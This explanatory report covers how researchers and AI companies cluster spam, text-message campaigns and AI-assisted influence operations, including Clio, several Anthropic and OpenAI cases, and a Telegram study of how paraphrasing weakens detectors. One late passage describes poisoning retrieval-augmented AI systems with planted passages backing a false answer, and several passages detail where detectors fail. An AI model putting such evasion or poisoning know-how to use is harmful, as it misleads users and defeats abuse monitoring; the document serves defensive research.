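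Grouping by content also revealed links between senders that their addresses alone would not have shown. Some of the Brazilian decoys' traffic came through proxies, which pass on any internet connection, and some through open relays, which are mail servers that accept messages from anyone. The proxy traffic came from only 14 countries and the relay traffic from 142, yet a tenth of the campaigns used both routes. Calais and colleagues inferred that spammers connected to the proxies directly and reached the relays through hijacked machines around the world. If so, a campaign that used both routes had a small set of addresses close to the operator and a much larger set that led to victims, and its content linked the two sets.

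Simple matching rules can also group unrelated emails. Wei (2010), in *Clustering Spam Domains and Hosts*, merged emails with identical subject lines, then merged groups that linked to the same domain (website name). One cluster contained more than 67 per cent of the emails with links, including advertisements for many different shops, because a few common subject lines had connected them. When Wei required two domains to share at least three subject lines, this cluster split into 26 large ones and many tiny ones. The websites looked consistent within 25 of the 26 large clusters.

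Another of Wei's clusters was probably the work of one operation, though it also looked like a false merge because its emails advertised 22 different websites. A hundred of its domains led to only six IP addresses and two sets of owner details, and each address hosted all 22 sites. Comparing the content of the sites would have split the cluster.

### What timing could and could not do

Pathak, Qian and colleagues, in *Botnet Spam Campaigns Can Be Long Lasting* (2009), tested whether sending patterns could make up for the weaknesses of links as a way to group spam. They ran a decoy open relay for five months and grouped the spam it received by link. A person then read one message from each group and sorted most of the groups into seven campaigns, which comprised 52 million messages from over 150,000 machines.

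Sorting by hand showed that spammers could easily defeat grouping by link. A campaign for an online bookshop used 1,567 different links on 31 domains, so matching links would have split it. Conversely, one domain appeared in separate campaigns for software and an adult website. Spammers could also hide the real link behind a redirect, or add links to innocent sites.

An earlier system by Yinglian Xie and colleagues identified botnet links by looking for those that arrived from more than 20 separate networks within five days. Pathak and colleagues rebuilt this rule and applied it to their own data. Even among spam whose links came from enough networks, the rule missed 98.21 per cent. With the limit extended to 20 days, it still missed 79.21 per cent. Campaigns could last much longer than the rule allowed, in some cases 99 days.

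This seems to conflict with the 12-hour campaigns at Hotmail. Part of the difference may come from how campaigns were defined. When a spammer rewrites a message, software that relies on wording and links may count it as a new campaign, while a person can see that it still advertises the same bookshop. The Hotmail data also covered only nine days.

Sending patterns were more useful for connecting one campaign's machines with another's. Pathak and colleagues measured the overlap between the sets of machines A and B that sent two campaigns:

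overlap = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

The machines used by two unrelated campaigns, one for an adult drug and one for software, overlapped by 48 per cent. The bookshop campaign shared almost no machines with any other.

The researchers then examined 6,550 machines that had sent both the drug and the software campaigns, each in a single burst. About 70 per cent started the two within an hour of each other, which suggests that they finished one job and collected the next from the same controller. The timing alone doesn't prove a shared controller, because a computer with two separate infections might start both jobs soon after its owner switched it on. The number of machines that sent both campaigns is stronger evidence, since separate infections would have to coincide on thousands of machines.

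Only three of the 6,550 machines emailed the same recipient in both campaigns. Each machine emailed only about 32 people per campaign, so there was little chance of overlap even without coordination.

### Finding bots that the investigators had not seen

An investigator who collects spam at one place sees only the bots that send mail there. Stringhini and colleagues built BotMagnifier to find the other bots from their behavior, without reading their messages.

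The investigators started with the spam sent to unused email addresses at an American internet provider, about 924,000 messages a day. Their software turned subject lines into templates by replacing names and numbers with placeholders, so "john, get 90% discounts!" matched the same offer to someone else at a different percentage. The computers that used one template on one day formed a starting group. The investigators kept only groups of more than 1,000 IP addresses. When they tried groups of 200, about 60 per cent of the IP addresses that the program then added to them were probably legitimate servers.

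The program then searched a log of who had tried to send mail to whom. It came from Spamhaus, a service that mail servers consult to find out whether a sender is a known spammer. The log had no message text, but it covered about a hundred million deliveries a day to servers all over the internet. BotMagnifier added a computer to a campaign if, on that same day, it had contacted enough of the campaign's destination servers, had contacted no others, and had contacted at least one that no other known campaign had used. For a campaign with T destinations, "enough" meant

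N = 10 + 0.0008 × T

so a campaign with 50,000 destinations required 50 matches.

This time the researchers could check their results against a real botnet. They had records from 13 of the 30 servers that controlled Cutwail, a large spam botnet, and used those from nine servers for the test. BotMagnifier identified 144,317 addresses as Cutwail bots, and 23 per cent of these appeared in the nine servers' records. Because the nine servers controlled about 30 per cent of the botnet, about 30 per cent of the addresses should have appeared if every identification was correct. Some of the shortfall could be due to false merges. Of the addresses BotMagnifier added from the log, 3.8 per cent belonged to legitimate servers.

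Over four months, Stringhini and colleagues reduced 1,475 campaigns to 38 clusters, seven of which were large botnets. The rest included smaller botnets, spammers with their own servers and, as the researchers acknowledged, mistakes. Another 107 campaigns did not fit into any cluster.

To merge campaigns, the investigators looked for shared addresses and for similar mixes of countries among the bots or their targets. The overlap in addresses had to be at least 1/log₁₀(n) for a campaign of n machines, which is half for 100 machines and a quarter for 10,000. Requiring more overlap for smaller campaigns made it harder for a few doubly infected computers to cause two of them to be merged.

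They also ran captured copies of the bots' software in a laboratory. If a captured bot tried to send emails with the same subject template as a campaign in the wild, they labeled that campaign with the botnet's name. Wording could identify the network here because the researchers knew which program had produced it.

### The same method on text messages

Senders of text-message spam can use disposable SIM cards, so a phone number may reveal little about the next campaign. *Understanding Cross-Channel Abuse with SMS-Spam Support Infrastructure Attribution* (Srinivasan, Gupta and colleagues, 2016) focused instead on the websites in the messages. Its system, CHURN, started with 8.32 million complaints from 2011 to 2015, which contained 17,528 domain names.

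CHURN first grouped domains that had pointed to the same IP addresses, giving less weight to addresses that hosted many domains, much as TF-IDF gives less weight to common words. It then split large groups by how often people looked up each domain from day to day. It used text only in the last step, when it compared the words on the web pages in groups that still looked mixed.

The researchers tested each stage on 653 domains that they had sorted into six campaigns. The method placed 427 correctly using network records alone, 504 after adding the daily look-ups, and 650 after also adding the page text. The last figure overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers had labelled the domains by looking at their names and web pages, and the final stage used much the same evidence.

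A correct label also identified only a campaign, not the people behind it. The test counted fake gift-card offers in the names of Best Buy, Target and Walmart as three campaigns, though Srinivasan and colleagues elsewhere describe them as one. It took a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, to identify people behind the messages.

Researchers still use the two stages that Zhuang and colleagues used. In a 2024 study publicised by NC State, researchers collected 67,991 phishing messages from public websites that display text messages. They first grouped messages with near-identical wording into 35,128 campaigns, which averaged fewer than two messages each. They then looked for campaigns that shared infrastructure and identified just over 600 distinct operations.

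### Which of these signals an AI company has

An AI company can copy the text stage of this work more easily than the network stage. The table compares the evidence available to each.

| Evidence that spam investigators used | What an AI company has |
|---|---|
| Text of the messages | Prompts and outputs, before the operator edits them |
| Addresses of the sending computers | Addresses from which accounts connect, which may belong to an intermediary |
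| Times of sending | Times of requests, but not of publication |
| Web domains and phone numbers | Only those that appear in prompts, outputs or account details |
| Destinations of the messages | Nothing, unless the operator mentions them |
| Logs covering many mail servers | Nothing comparable, unless other companies share their records |
| Control-server records and captured bots | Usually nothing comparable |

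The company also has account records, such as registration details and payments, which Hotmail lacked for the outside computers that sent it mail. It can use its ordinary customers' logins to estimate how often IP addresses change, as Zhuang and colleagues did with MSN Messenger. It can also use Pathak and colleagues' formula to calculate how much the connecting addresses of two suspected campaigns overlap.

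An AI provider cannot reproduce BotMagnifier's use of shared destinations, because it doesn't see where the text ends up. It also can't count on finding a web link or phone number in the text. A spam email needs some way for the reader to respond, and Pathak and colleagues never saw spammers disguise the phone numbers they used. But an operator who uses an AI system can leave such details out of the prompt and add them to the finished text afterwards.

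## What have AI companies found by clustering their own traffic?

Anthropic clustered conversations on its own service and found groups of accounts that were producing search-engine spam, running sexual role-play from one shared prompt, and reselling access to its models. It described these cases in its December 2024 paper on Clio. In the larger operations that Anthropic and OpenAI have exposed since then, investigators relied on similar text along with shared hosting, timing, reused instructions and what the operators typed about themselves. The companies seldom explain whether a cluster started the investigation.

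### How Clio groups conversations

Clio first has a language model answer a question about every conversation, such as what task the user wants done. For one of the agency's prompts in the drill example, the answer might be "write a positive review of a power tool". The model has instructions to leave out private details. The *Clio* paper calls each answer a facet. A program can compute some other facets, such as the number of turns, without a model.

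The second stage turns each answer into an embedding and groups the embeddings with k-means. Clio therefore clusters summaries rather than prompts, and loses most of the evidence in the wording. Two prompts that share 35 of their 41 shingles may look no more alike than two prompts by strangers who wanted the same thing. But Clio can match requests that are worded differently or written in different languages.

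In the third stage, a model reads a sample of conversations from each cluster and writes a title and a short description. One run can produce thousands of clusters, so the fourth stage uses k-means and a model to arrange them in a hierarchy. An analyst can then move from a broad cluster such as "writing assistance" to a narrower one such as "assistance writing a dark comedy", or view the clusters on a map and colour them by size, growth or the share of conversations that safety classifiers flagged. Anthropic put the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

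This process can miss a small campaign. Anthropic ran Clio on a random sample of a million conversations and got thousands of clusters. If there were 4,000, the average cluster would hold 250 conversations, so the sixty drill reviews would probably be grouped with other product reviews. Sampling also shrinks a campaign, since a sample of one conversation in ten would contain only about six of the sixty. Clio can also produce false splits, where several clusters describe the same behaviour.

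### What the 94 per cent measures

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats in several languages. The researchers divided broad categories into narrower ones and generated chats to fit them. Clio received only the chats, formed its own clusters and assigned each to a broad category. It recovered the original categories with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

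The test measures how well Clio recovers topics, but not operators, because the synthetic chats had no operators behind them. If an agency sent sixty requests for drill reviews, a student sent one, and Clio put them all under product reviews, the test would count every request as correct. For an investigator, grouping the student with the agency would be a false merge. If the agency also asked for a logo and help with a customs form, the test would count it as correct to put those requests in other clusters, but for the investigator, separating them from the agency's other requests would be a false split.

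Grouping by author is much harder, as Pham and colleagues' scores on real conversations showed.

### Three networks of accounts

Anthropic's research version of Clio drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and a model then removes clusters whose descriptions contain private information. The version used for safety work skips both steps, and a small number of authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Keeping the minimum size would hide some misuse, since a thousand requests from three accounts could fall below the minimum number of accounts.

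Accounts in the first of the three networks requested keywords for search engine optimisation, the practice of making web pages rank higher in search results. Clio grouped a large number of conversations in which many accounts asked for keywords about the same topic. Website owners make such requests every day, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff found the network in late September 2024, investigated the accounts, concluded they were automated and coordinated, and removed them.

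In the second case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to get Claude, Anthropic's model, to engage in sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic forbids such content but doesn't generally ban an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated, so it had to rule out that unrelated people had copied the same prompt. Anthropic reports that further investigation established the coordination, but it doesn't describe the evidence.

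In the third case, Clio drew staff's attention to a large amount of traffic from several accounts, and they determined that the owners were reselling access to Claude without permission. The volume of messages may have mattered more than their similarity, since a reseller's customers can ask for anything.

Anthropic adds that several of these attempts used formats that simple string matching would have missed. It doesn't give the number of accounts in any of the three networks.

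Clio can also show where classifiers fail. Anthropic had a model rate how concerning each conversation looked, from 1 to 5, and compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations its classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but they differed in some clusters. In one cluster, of unconstrained fictional role-play with sensitive themes, the classifiers had flagged only 31 per cent of conversations.

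This comparison would probably not have exposed the keyword network, because each of the network's conversations was harmless on its own. An analyst would have had to notice that the cluster was oddly large or that too many accounts had picked the same subject.

### What Anthropic has learned about the tool since

Anthropic changed Clio's name to Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each used it on about 250,000 conversations. The groups wrote their own questions for the model to answer and first tried them on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, where users do different things.

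The outside researchers couldn't read the conversations behind their clusters, so they had little chance of catching such errors. Anthropic's authorised safety staff can check for them by reading conversations flagged for violations.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that cluster descriptions sometimes overstate harm, partly because the prompt that produces them slightly favours clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. A badly worded question can also cause overstatement. If the model is asked what went wrong in each conversation and has no option to answer "nothing", it will find a fault every time, and ordinary conversations will end up in clusters about problems. An analyst who reads only a cluster's title could therefore suspect a campaign when the cluster is a product of the question's wording.

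The appendix also describes a privacy test by a team at Imperial College London. The team could not identify any user, but it connected one cluster to a popular open-source project because phrases from the software appeared in the cluster's description. Unrelated people who used the same tool had produced conversations similar enough to group together.

### What linked the accounts in the influence operations of 2026

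Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes nine cases of influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. In five of them, Anthropic removed a single Claude account, so there were no other Claude accounts to link it to. The important links were between websites or social media accounts. Two more cases each cover separate operations, run by Russian state-media workers in one case and Iranian institutions in the other. Only the remaining two involved several Claude accounts in one operation.

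The table shows four of the nine, including those two.

| Case | What investigators linked | Linking signals | Operator | Client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh (GTG-54006) | 29 Claude accounts | One custom program and one batch format | One person in Gaibandha District | None found |
| Fake news sites (GTG-54002) | About 70 websites, 70 matching X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | Shared hosting and deployment identifier, registration dates, near-identical articles within three minutes | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Unknown |
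| Kenya (GTG-54004) | Political tweets and posts for retail brands | One template, word for word | One person, not identified | Unknown for the political work |
| Iranian opposition (GTG-84006) | Users with no shared account infrastructure | Shared AI agent platform, one playbook, a distinctive slogan, jobs at the same media outlets | People tied to an exiled opposition movement | No separate client reported |

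#### A fixed format

The operator in Bangladesh wrote a program to request invented news from Claude favouring the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. Every batch had 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, or at least 100 batches. If these were spread evenly over the operator's 29 accounts, each account had three or four batches, so someone who checked a single account would have seen little repetition.

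The repetition is much easier to see across accounts. Many people might ask for political news in Bengali, but hardly anyone else would ask for 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts every time. Clustering by topic could miss this pattern if the summaries left out the numbers, but comparing the prompts themselves would probably catch it.

The format can identify the program, though, but not the person running it. If the operator had given a friend a copy of the program, the friend's accounts would have produced the same batches. Anthropic concluded that one person rotated through all 29 accounts to evade its limits and detection, but its description of the case doesn't explain how it ruled out a second user. Account records can sometimes show who was involved. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which concerns rival laboratories that used Claude's outputs to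 train their own models, describes tracing accounts to specific researchers through request metadata.

Anthropic found no proof that the Awami League directed or paid for the fake news. The content served the party's interests, but a supporter working alone could also have made it to help the party.

The Kenyan operator used one account and ordered tweets in batches of exactly 50. Some praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart. The operator used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands, with a link in every fifth post of one promotion. Comparing the prompts by wording would put the political and retail prompts in one cluster, which is the right result for someone looking for the operator. Comparing them by topic would separate them, which is more useful for someone looking for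 the clients.

Anthropic thinks the use of one playbook both for the government and against the opposition is consistent with a single electoral effort. The shared playbook seems weak evidence for that, because the operator also used it to advertise shops. The content of the political tweets is better evidence, because both sets would help the ruling coalition. Anthropic calls alignment with the coalition plausible but has not identified the organisation responsible.

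#### Timing and shared hosting

On 11 September 2025, websites that looked like independent local newsrooms published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) within three minutes of one another. The articles differed in tone to suit readers in different regions. This could still be innocent, because newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency also publish near-identical articles within minutes.

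The hosting was stronger evidence of a common operator. Someone had registered the domains from France within ten weeks and put all the sites on shared infrastructure, where a single software installation served them. The installation's identifier tied about 70 websites to one operator account. The reporters named on the articles didn't exist, and many of the X accounts that commented on them were created in the same two months as the websites. A news agency's customers might share a hosting company, but they would be unlikely to share all of these features.

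Matching articles by text similarity alone would have found only part of the network. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and the operator had Claude rewrite some stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. The prompts were far more regular, and all specified the same structured output, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. Anthropic could therefore see a common template behind articles with opposing slants.

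Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company but could not establish who commissioned the articles. The sites took different sides in different countries, as one would expect of a company writing for various paying clients. Anthropic saw signs that one or more clients had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the DRC. The network published 318 articles about the DRC, most of them favourable to its government, and most of the fake personas that first followed its X accounts had ties to the country. But these articles were less than 4 per cent of the total, and Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work.

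An investigator might also want to tell an operator's clients apart. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an earlier case in which one operator ran more than a hundred social media accounts for clients in several countries, with a different set of narratives for each client. Grouping those posts by narrative would give a count closer to the number of clients than to the number of operators.

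#### One playbook and no shared infrastructure

Spam investigators' methods of comparing sending machines would have failed in the Iranian opposition case because the users shared no account infrastructure. The users also showed no visible signs of coordination, but Anthropic still linked them to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and to its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran.

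The users worked through a shared AI agent platform, software that lets a model carry out tasks without a person directing each session. Each workspace kept its own memory files, with lists of banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace. One user had loaded the MEK's founding doctrine so that others could reuse it. Much of the output changed the Iranian protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" to the MEK's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom".

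Any supporter of the movement might use its slogan or quote its doctrine. Matching instructions for evading detection are a stronger signal, since outsiders would be less likely to have them. Anthropic also established that at least four of the people involved worked for the National Council's official media outlets, which it could not have learned by comparing texts.

Even with this evidence, Anthropic could not verify how centrally the operation was controlled. Users mentioned approval by a committee and repeatedly wrote "per our contract", which suggests somebody was giving them work. Anthropic called the operation distributed, and one movement's media staff may well have shared tools and aims without a single person or office running every account.

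Reused instructions may become more useful to investigators. Anthropic reports that operators increasingly keep their instructions in persistent files and reuse some of them almost verbatim across hundreds of sessions. The instructions remain near-duplicates even if the people using such a file don't know one another, their accounts have nothing in common, and their posts all differ. But as with the Bangladeshi program, anyone who obtains a copy of the file can produce the same match.

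### What OpenAI could link, and where it stopped

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a ChatGPT user with links to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. The user asked for seven tweets in one prompt, and OpenAI later found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. OpenAI could see that all six came from one request, but a platform that compared their wording might have seen nothing unusual because each text was different.

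This is strong evidence of where the text came from, but much weaker evidence of who ran the accounts. None of them declared a connection to Rybar, and one had over 600,000 followers while another had 827. OpenAI couldn't confirm how the text reached them, and they also seem to have posted material that its models didn't write. Six people who each received a tweet from Rybar would have produced the same evidence as one person with six accounts. Rybar may also have had clients, since the user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services Rybar could offer, including running accounts on X and Telegram and supplying a network of accounts to amplify posts.

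In another case in the same report, clustering prompts by wording would have wrongly split one operation into separate clusters. The operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. A for-hire user in Pakistan wrote prompts in English, and users elsewhere, including some probably in Armenia and Uruguay, wrote mainly in Russian. They all generated content in Argentinian Spanish for the same campaign.

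Comparing the outputs would have made the two groups look more similar, but the prompts contained more direct evidence of a link. One Russian-speaking user asked ChatGPT to translate instructions that seemed to be for a colleague in Pakistan, including how many posts to publish each day and how to make the fake accounts look convincing. This request is much stronger evidence that the groups were connected than their shared interest in Rudnev.

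Sometimes an AI company has to link accounts whose posts its models didn't write. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes ChatGPT users, probably in China, who generated comments and cartoons against American trade policy for accounts on X. A second group of X accounts falsely claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. OpenAI found no sign that its models had written the second group's posts, so it could not use prompts to connect the two groups.

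OpenAI looked at the accounts' behaviour instead. Accounts in the second group reposted material from the first, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. OpenAI then checked everyone else who had quoted that tweet. All of them appeared to be fake accounts, created in late 2025 and with few or no followers. The link would have been much weaker if ordinary users had also been quoting the tweet. OpenAI concluded that the accounts were all probably part of one operation.

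OpenAI was more cautious about a link to an older Chinese campaign. An X account in the new operation had posted images of the Philippine president that accounts from the older one had already shared. OpenAI did not consider this enough to establish a connection, although it added to the impression that the activity was related. Images are easy to copy, and nothing else connecting the new operation to the older one matched the close timing and repeated contact between the two newer groups.

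Near-duplicate text can also mislead investigators about who the operator is. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT users in Russia who promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts in Israel. Investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they reviewed on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Software that clustered those articles with their originals would have grouped the institute with Cambridge University Press. OpenAI also found traces of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia.

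### How the investigations began

For most of these cases, the company disclosed little about how it first noticed them. Of the nine influence cases in Anthropic's 2026 report, two began with outside tips. OpenAI supplied the tip about Kenya after seeing a banned user return to its service, and researchers who track the Russian mercenary company Wagner supplied the other. Anthropic attributes two more cases to "internal detections" and the remaining five to its investigations. It doesn't credit Clio or any other clustering tool with discovering any of the nine. The closest any case came to being discovered through similarity was the one involving near-identical articles about the DRC, but those were on public websites, not in Claude's traffic.

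Clustering may still have played a part. Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that it had used its classifiers, Clio and the hierarchical summaries described earlier to detect and investigate the cases in that year's report, but it didn't say which tool had found which case. OpenAI says it generally looks for patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges with a model, but it doesn't mention a clustering tool in the cases above. It credits a lead from Meta in another case, an operation that placed pro-Russian articles in African news outlets.

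The published cases are also all successes, and they are unusual. Anthropic describes the cases it selected as the most notable and novel activity it found, not as typical misuse. The reports don't give figures for how many suspicious clusters staff examined and dismissed, how often an apparent campaign turned out to be unrelated customers, or how many campaigns the methods missed. The *Clio* paper states that the tool cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

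Without those numbers, nobody outside the companies can calculate an error rate. For example, if Anthropic's staff had found three coordinated networks in 2024, the company could have published the same three cases whether staff had opened ten suspicious clusters or three hundred. Clustering would look like a very efficient way to find misuse if they had opened ten, but a source of mostly false leads if they had opened three hundred.

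## What does paraphrasing do to the clusters?

Paraphrasing breaks up clusters that rely on shared wording. Embeddings can often regroup the messages, but they work less well when a campaign posts rarely or when the surrounding messages are also AI-written. An AI company may be able to link the messages more easily than a social platform can, because it can see the prompts, and one fixed prompt can produce many differently worded outputs.

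Researchers can rarely measure these effects on a real platform, because nobody has a full list of the accounts in each campaign. *TeleTwin* describes a workaround in which researchers wrote their own campaigns, added them to real data from the messaging service Telegram, and checked whether standard methods could find them.

### Planting campaigns among real channels

The researchers collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels broadcast to their subscribers between March and August 2025. The channels posted mainly in English or Russian, and about a fifth of the messages concerned Israel's conflicts with Gaza and Iran.

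The researchers then invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels and mixed the campaigns' posts into two weeks of this data. Each invented channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. In most campaigns, each channel also published four posts a day that pushed the campaign's story. A language model wrote all of these posts, and the researchers never put any of them on Telegram.

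The campaigns came in four styles. In a copied campaign, every channel posted the same text. In a paraphrased campaign, each channel posted its own rewording. In a cross-lingual campaign, half the channels posted in Russian and half in English. In a persona campaign, each channel restated the claim in the voice of its adopted persona.

Some stories named invented organisations, such as a relief group that supposedly diverted aid convoys. Others were generic, such as a rumour that a new humanitarian corridor would open. The researchers tried 20 combinations of style, story, size, timing and other features, and generated each one three times, with new text each time.

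They tested five detectors. The first three looked for identical text, shared links or posts made at the same moments. The fourth measured word overlap using the cosine of TF-IDF vectors, and the fifth compared embeddings from a model that covers both languages. The last two counted two posts as a match if their similarity passed a threshold and they were no more than six hours apart.

To get from matching posts to suspicious channels, the software counts the matching pairs c between two channels and adjusts for the number of posts each has published, n₁ and n₂:

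w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

A channel's score is the sum of its five highest values of w. Without the adjustment, large news channels ranked above the campaign, because channels that cover the same events inevitably publish many similar posts.

Suppose a campaign channel publishes 14 posts a day, four of them for the campaign, and each of those four matches one post by each of the other members. Then w is 4/14, or 0.29, for each pair, and five such links give the channel a score of about 1.4.

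### What each detector found

The researchers report each detector's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen campaign channel higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 1 means that every campaign channel ranked above every ordinary one, and random scoring would give 0.5.

The table gives the AUC for the three detectors that compare text. Campaigns have ten channels, a named story and four campaign posts per channel per day unless the first column lists a different setting. A range covers campaigns that posted within five minutes and campaigns that spread their posts over six hours.

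| Campaign | Identical text | Word overlap | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased | 0.41 | 0.86–0.88 | 1.00 |
| Cross-lingual | 0.42–0.44 | 0.91–0.92 | 1.00 |
| Persona | 0.41–0.46 | 0.91–0.93 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, 5 channels | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, 20 channels | 0.53 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, generic story | 0.43 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Persona, generic story | 0.43 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
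| Paraphrased, generic story, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Persona, generic story, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Matching identical text worked perfectly on copies but fell to chance on all the reworded campaigns, with an AUC between 0.36 and 0.53. Most of these values are a little below 0.5, presumably because some ordinary channels also post identical text.

Rewording the posts did not hide their timing or shared links. The timing detector still scored 0.95 on paraphrased campaigns that posted within five minutes, and the link detector scored 1.00 on those whose posts shared a link. Each detector scored close to chance on campaigns that lacked the feature it detects.

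Word overlap still worked fairly well on named stories, because a paraphrase usually keeps an organisation's name and TF-IDF gives rare names a lot of weight. The score fell to 0.63 for a campaign of five channels, where each member had only four others to match. It fell to 0.81 for a paraphrased campaign during the first two weeks of the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025, when ordinary channels posted far more about the same events.

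The paper doesn't explain two puzzling word-overlap results. Generic stories lowered the score for paraphrased campaigns but hardly changed it for persona campaigns. Cross-lingual campaigns scored above 0.9, even though each channel had only four others writing in its language, the same number as in the campaign of five. The effect of any single feature on word overlap is therefore less certain than it might appear from the table.

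Embeddings ranked the campaign almost perfectly whenever each channel published four campaign posts a day, regardless of translation or campaign size. These scores may somewhat overstate how well embeddings would do on real campaigns, which often push claims that thousands of unconnected people are also repeating. The researchers had invented the stories, so no ordinary channel was discussing the fictitious relief group. The generic rumours are a more realistic test, and embeddings still scored 1.00 on them at four posts a day.

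### Why a good AUC can come with a useless shortlist

At one campaign post a day, embeddings had an AUC of 0.94 for the paraphrased campaign and 0.87 for the persona campaign. Even so, on average only one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the paraphrased campaign, a precision of 0.10. For the persona campaign the precision was 0.03, or about one campaign channel in every three such lists.

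Both figures can be right because ordinary channels greatly outnumber campaign channels. An AUC of 0.94 means that a typical campaign channel ranks above 94 per cent of the 195 ordinary channels. The other 6 per cent, about 12 channels, are enough to fill the top ten. At an AUC of 0.87, about 25 ordinary channels rank above a typical campaign channel. Choosing ten of the 205 channels at random would give an expected precision of 0.05, so the shortlist for the persona campaign was no better than a random one.

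Each channel in the quiet campaign publishes ten cover posts and one campaign post a day. If only the campaign posts match, its w with each of the other five channels is at most about 1/11, which gives it a total score of at most about 0.45, compared with 1.4 for the busier campaign. In one week of July 2025, a tenth of the real channels the researchers examined scored above 0.44 with no campaign present. The quiet campaign's channels therefore score about the same as the ordinary channels that most resemble one another.

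On a service with a million ordinary accounts, about 60,000 of them would score above a typical campaign account at the same AUC of 0.94. The sixty drill reviews would be even harder to find this way, because each account posts only once and never builds a record of repeated matches.

### The cost of a looser threshold

To catch a quiet campaign, an analyst can lower the score at which the software flags a channel, but this can also flag more ordinary channels. The researchers measured how many by setting the threshold at the level that caught 80 per cent of the campaign channels. For campaigns with four posts a day, embeddings then flagged at most 0.3 per cent of ordinary channels, or less than one channel. For the quiet persona campaign, they flagged 16.6 per cent, or about 32 channels. The analyst would have a list of about 40 channels, eight of them from the campaign.

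These errors were more common for some political groups than others. The software flagged 30 per cent of the channels offering alternative commentary on geopolitics, 29 per cent of those that collect and republish open-source reports, and 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16 per cent of pro-Russian channels, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the Israeli ones.

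The word-overlap detector made different mistakes. In the wartime test it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5 per cent) and 8 per cent of the Palestinian and Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels, the exact rates could easily change in a larger sample. The researchers' explanation is that both detectors tend to flag channels that echo one another, such as those that relay the same news agencies. Which political group this affects most seems to depend on the detector and the week's events. A platform that banned channels based on these scores would punish some communities for using the same sources.

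Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, found the same trade-off in AI systems that look up documents before answering. An attacker can plant several passages that support one false answer in different words. These passages lie close together in an embedding, but so do honest passages about the same fact. Li, Guo and Xu scored how tightly the retrieved passages clustered. Across seven embedding models, this score separated poisoned questions from clean ones with an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.74.

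Li and colleagues still reduced the damage by always removing the most suspicious cluster. On questions where the system retrieved at least one planted passage, the attack's success rate fell from 58 to 17 per cent. But accuracy on clean questions fell from 33 to 19 per cent, because the filter also removed genuine passages that agreed with one another.

### When AI also wrote the ordinary messages

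The Telegram campaigns stood out partly because the real channels around them were varied. The researchers also placed campaigns in a simulated version of Telegram, where a language model played 100 of the channels, and every detector failed. Embeddings had found the paraphrased campaign perfectly among real channels, but in the simulation their AUC was about 0.6. At the threshold that caught 80 per cent of the campaign, they flagged between 62 and 72 of the 120 ordinary channels.

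The simulated channels were too much alike. They reacted to the same news reports, wrote in the style of the same model, and discussed the conflict far more often than the real channels they imitated. The median score of an ordinary channel was 0.14 in the real data and 6.1 in the simulation. A score can be this high because one post can match many others. The campaign channels also published about 45 cover posts a day instead of ten. By the formula above, their four campaign posts would add only about 0.4 to their scores, which is hard to notice next to a median of 6.1.

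In some runs, the researchers let ordinary simulated channels read the campaign's posts. Fifteen of these channels then restated the paraphrased campaign's story in their own words, and the embedding detector wrongly flagged 11 of them as members of the campaign. That rate is not much higher than the detector's rate for ordinary channels overall, more than half of which it flagged. But the same mistake could happen on a real platform, because people persuaded by a campaign write posts that resemble its own.

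A simulation with one model exaggerates the problem, because real people use many different models and many people still write their own messages. In a separate test in *TeleTwin*, a simple program using only short runs of characters distinguished simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96. A campaign written by AI might therefore stand out by its style where most people write their own posts, though not where everyone else uses AI too.

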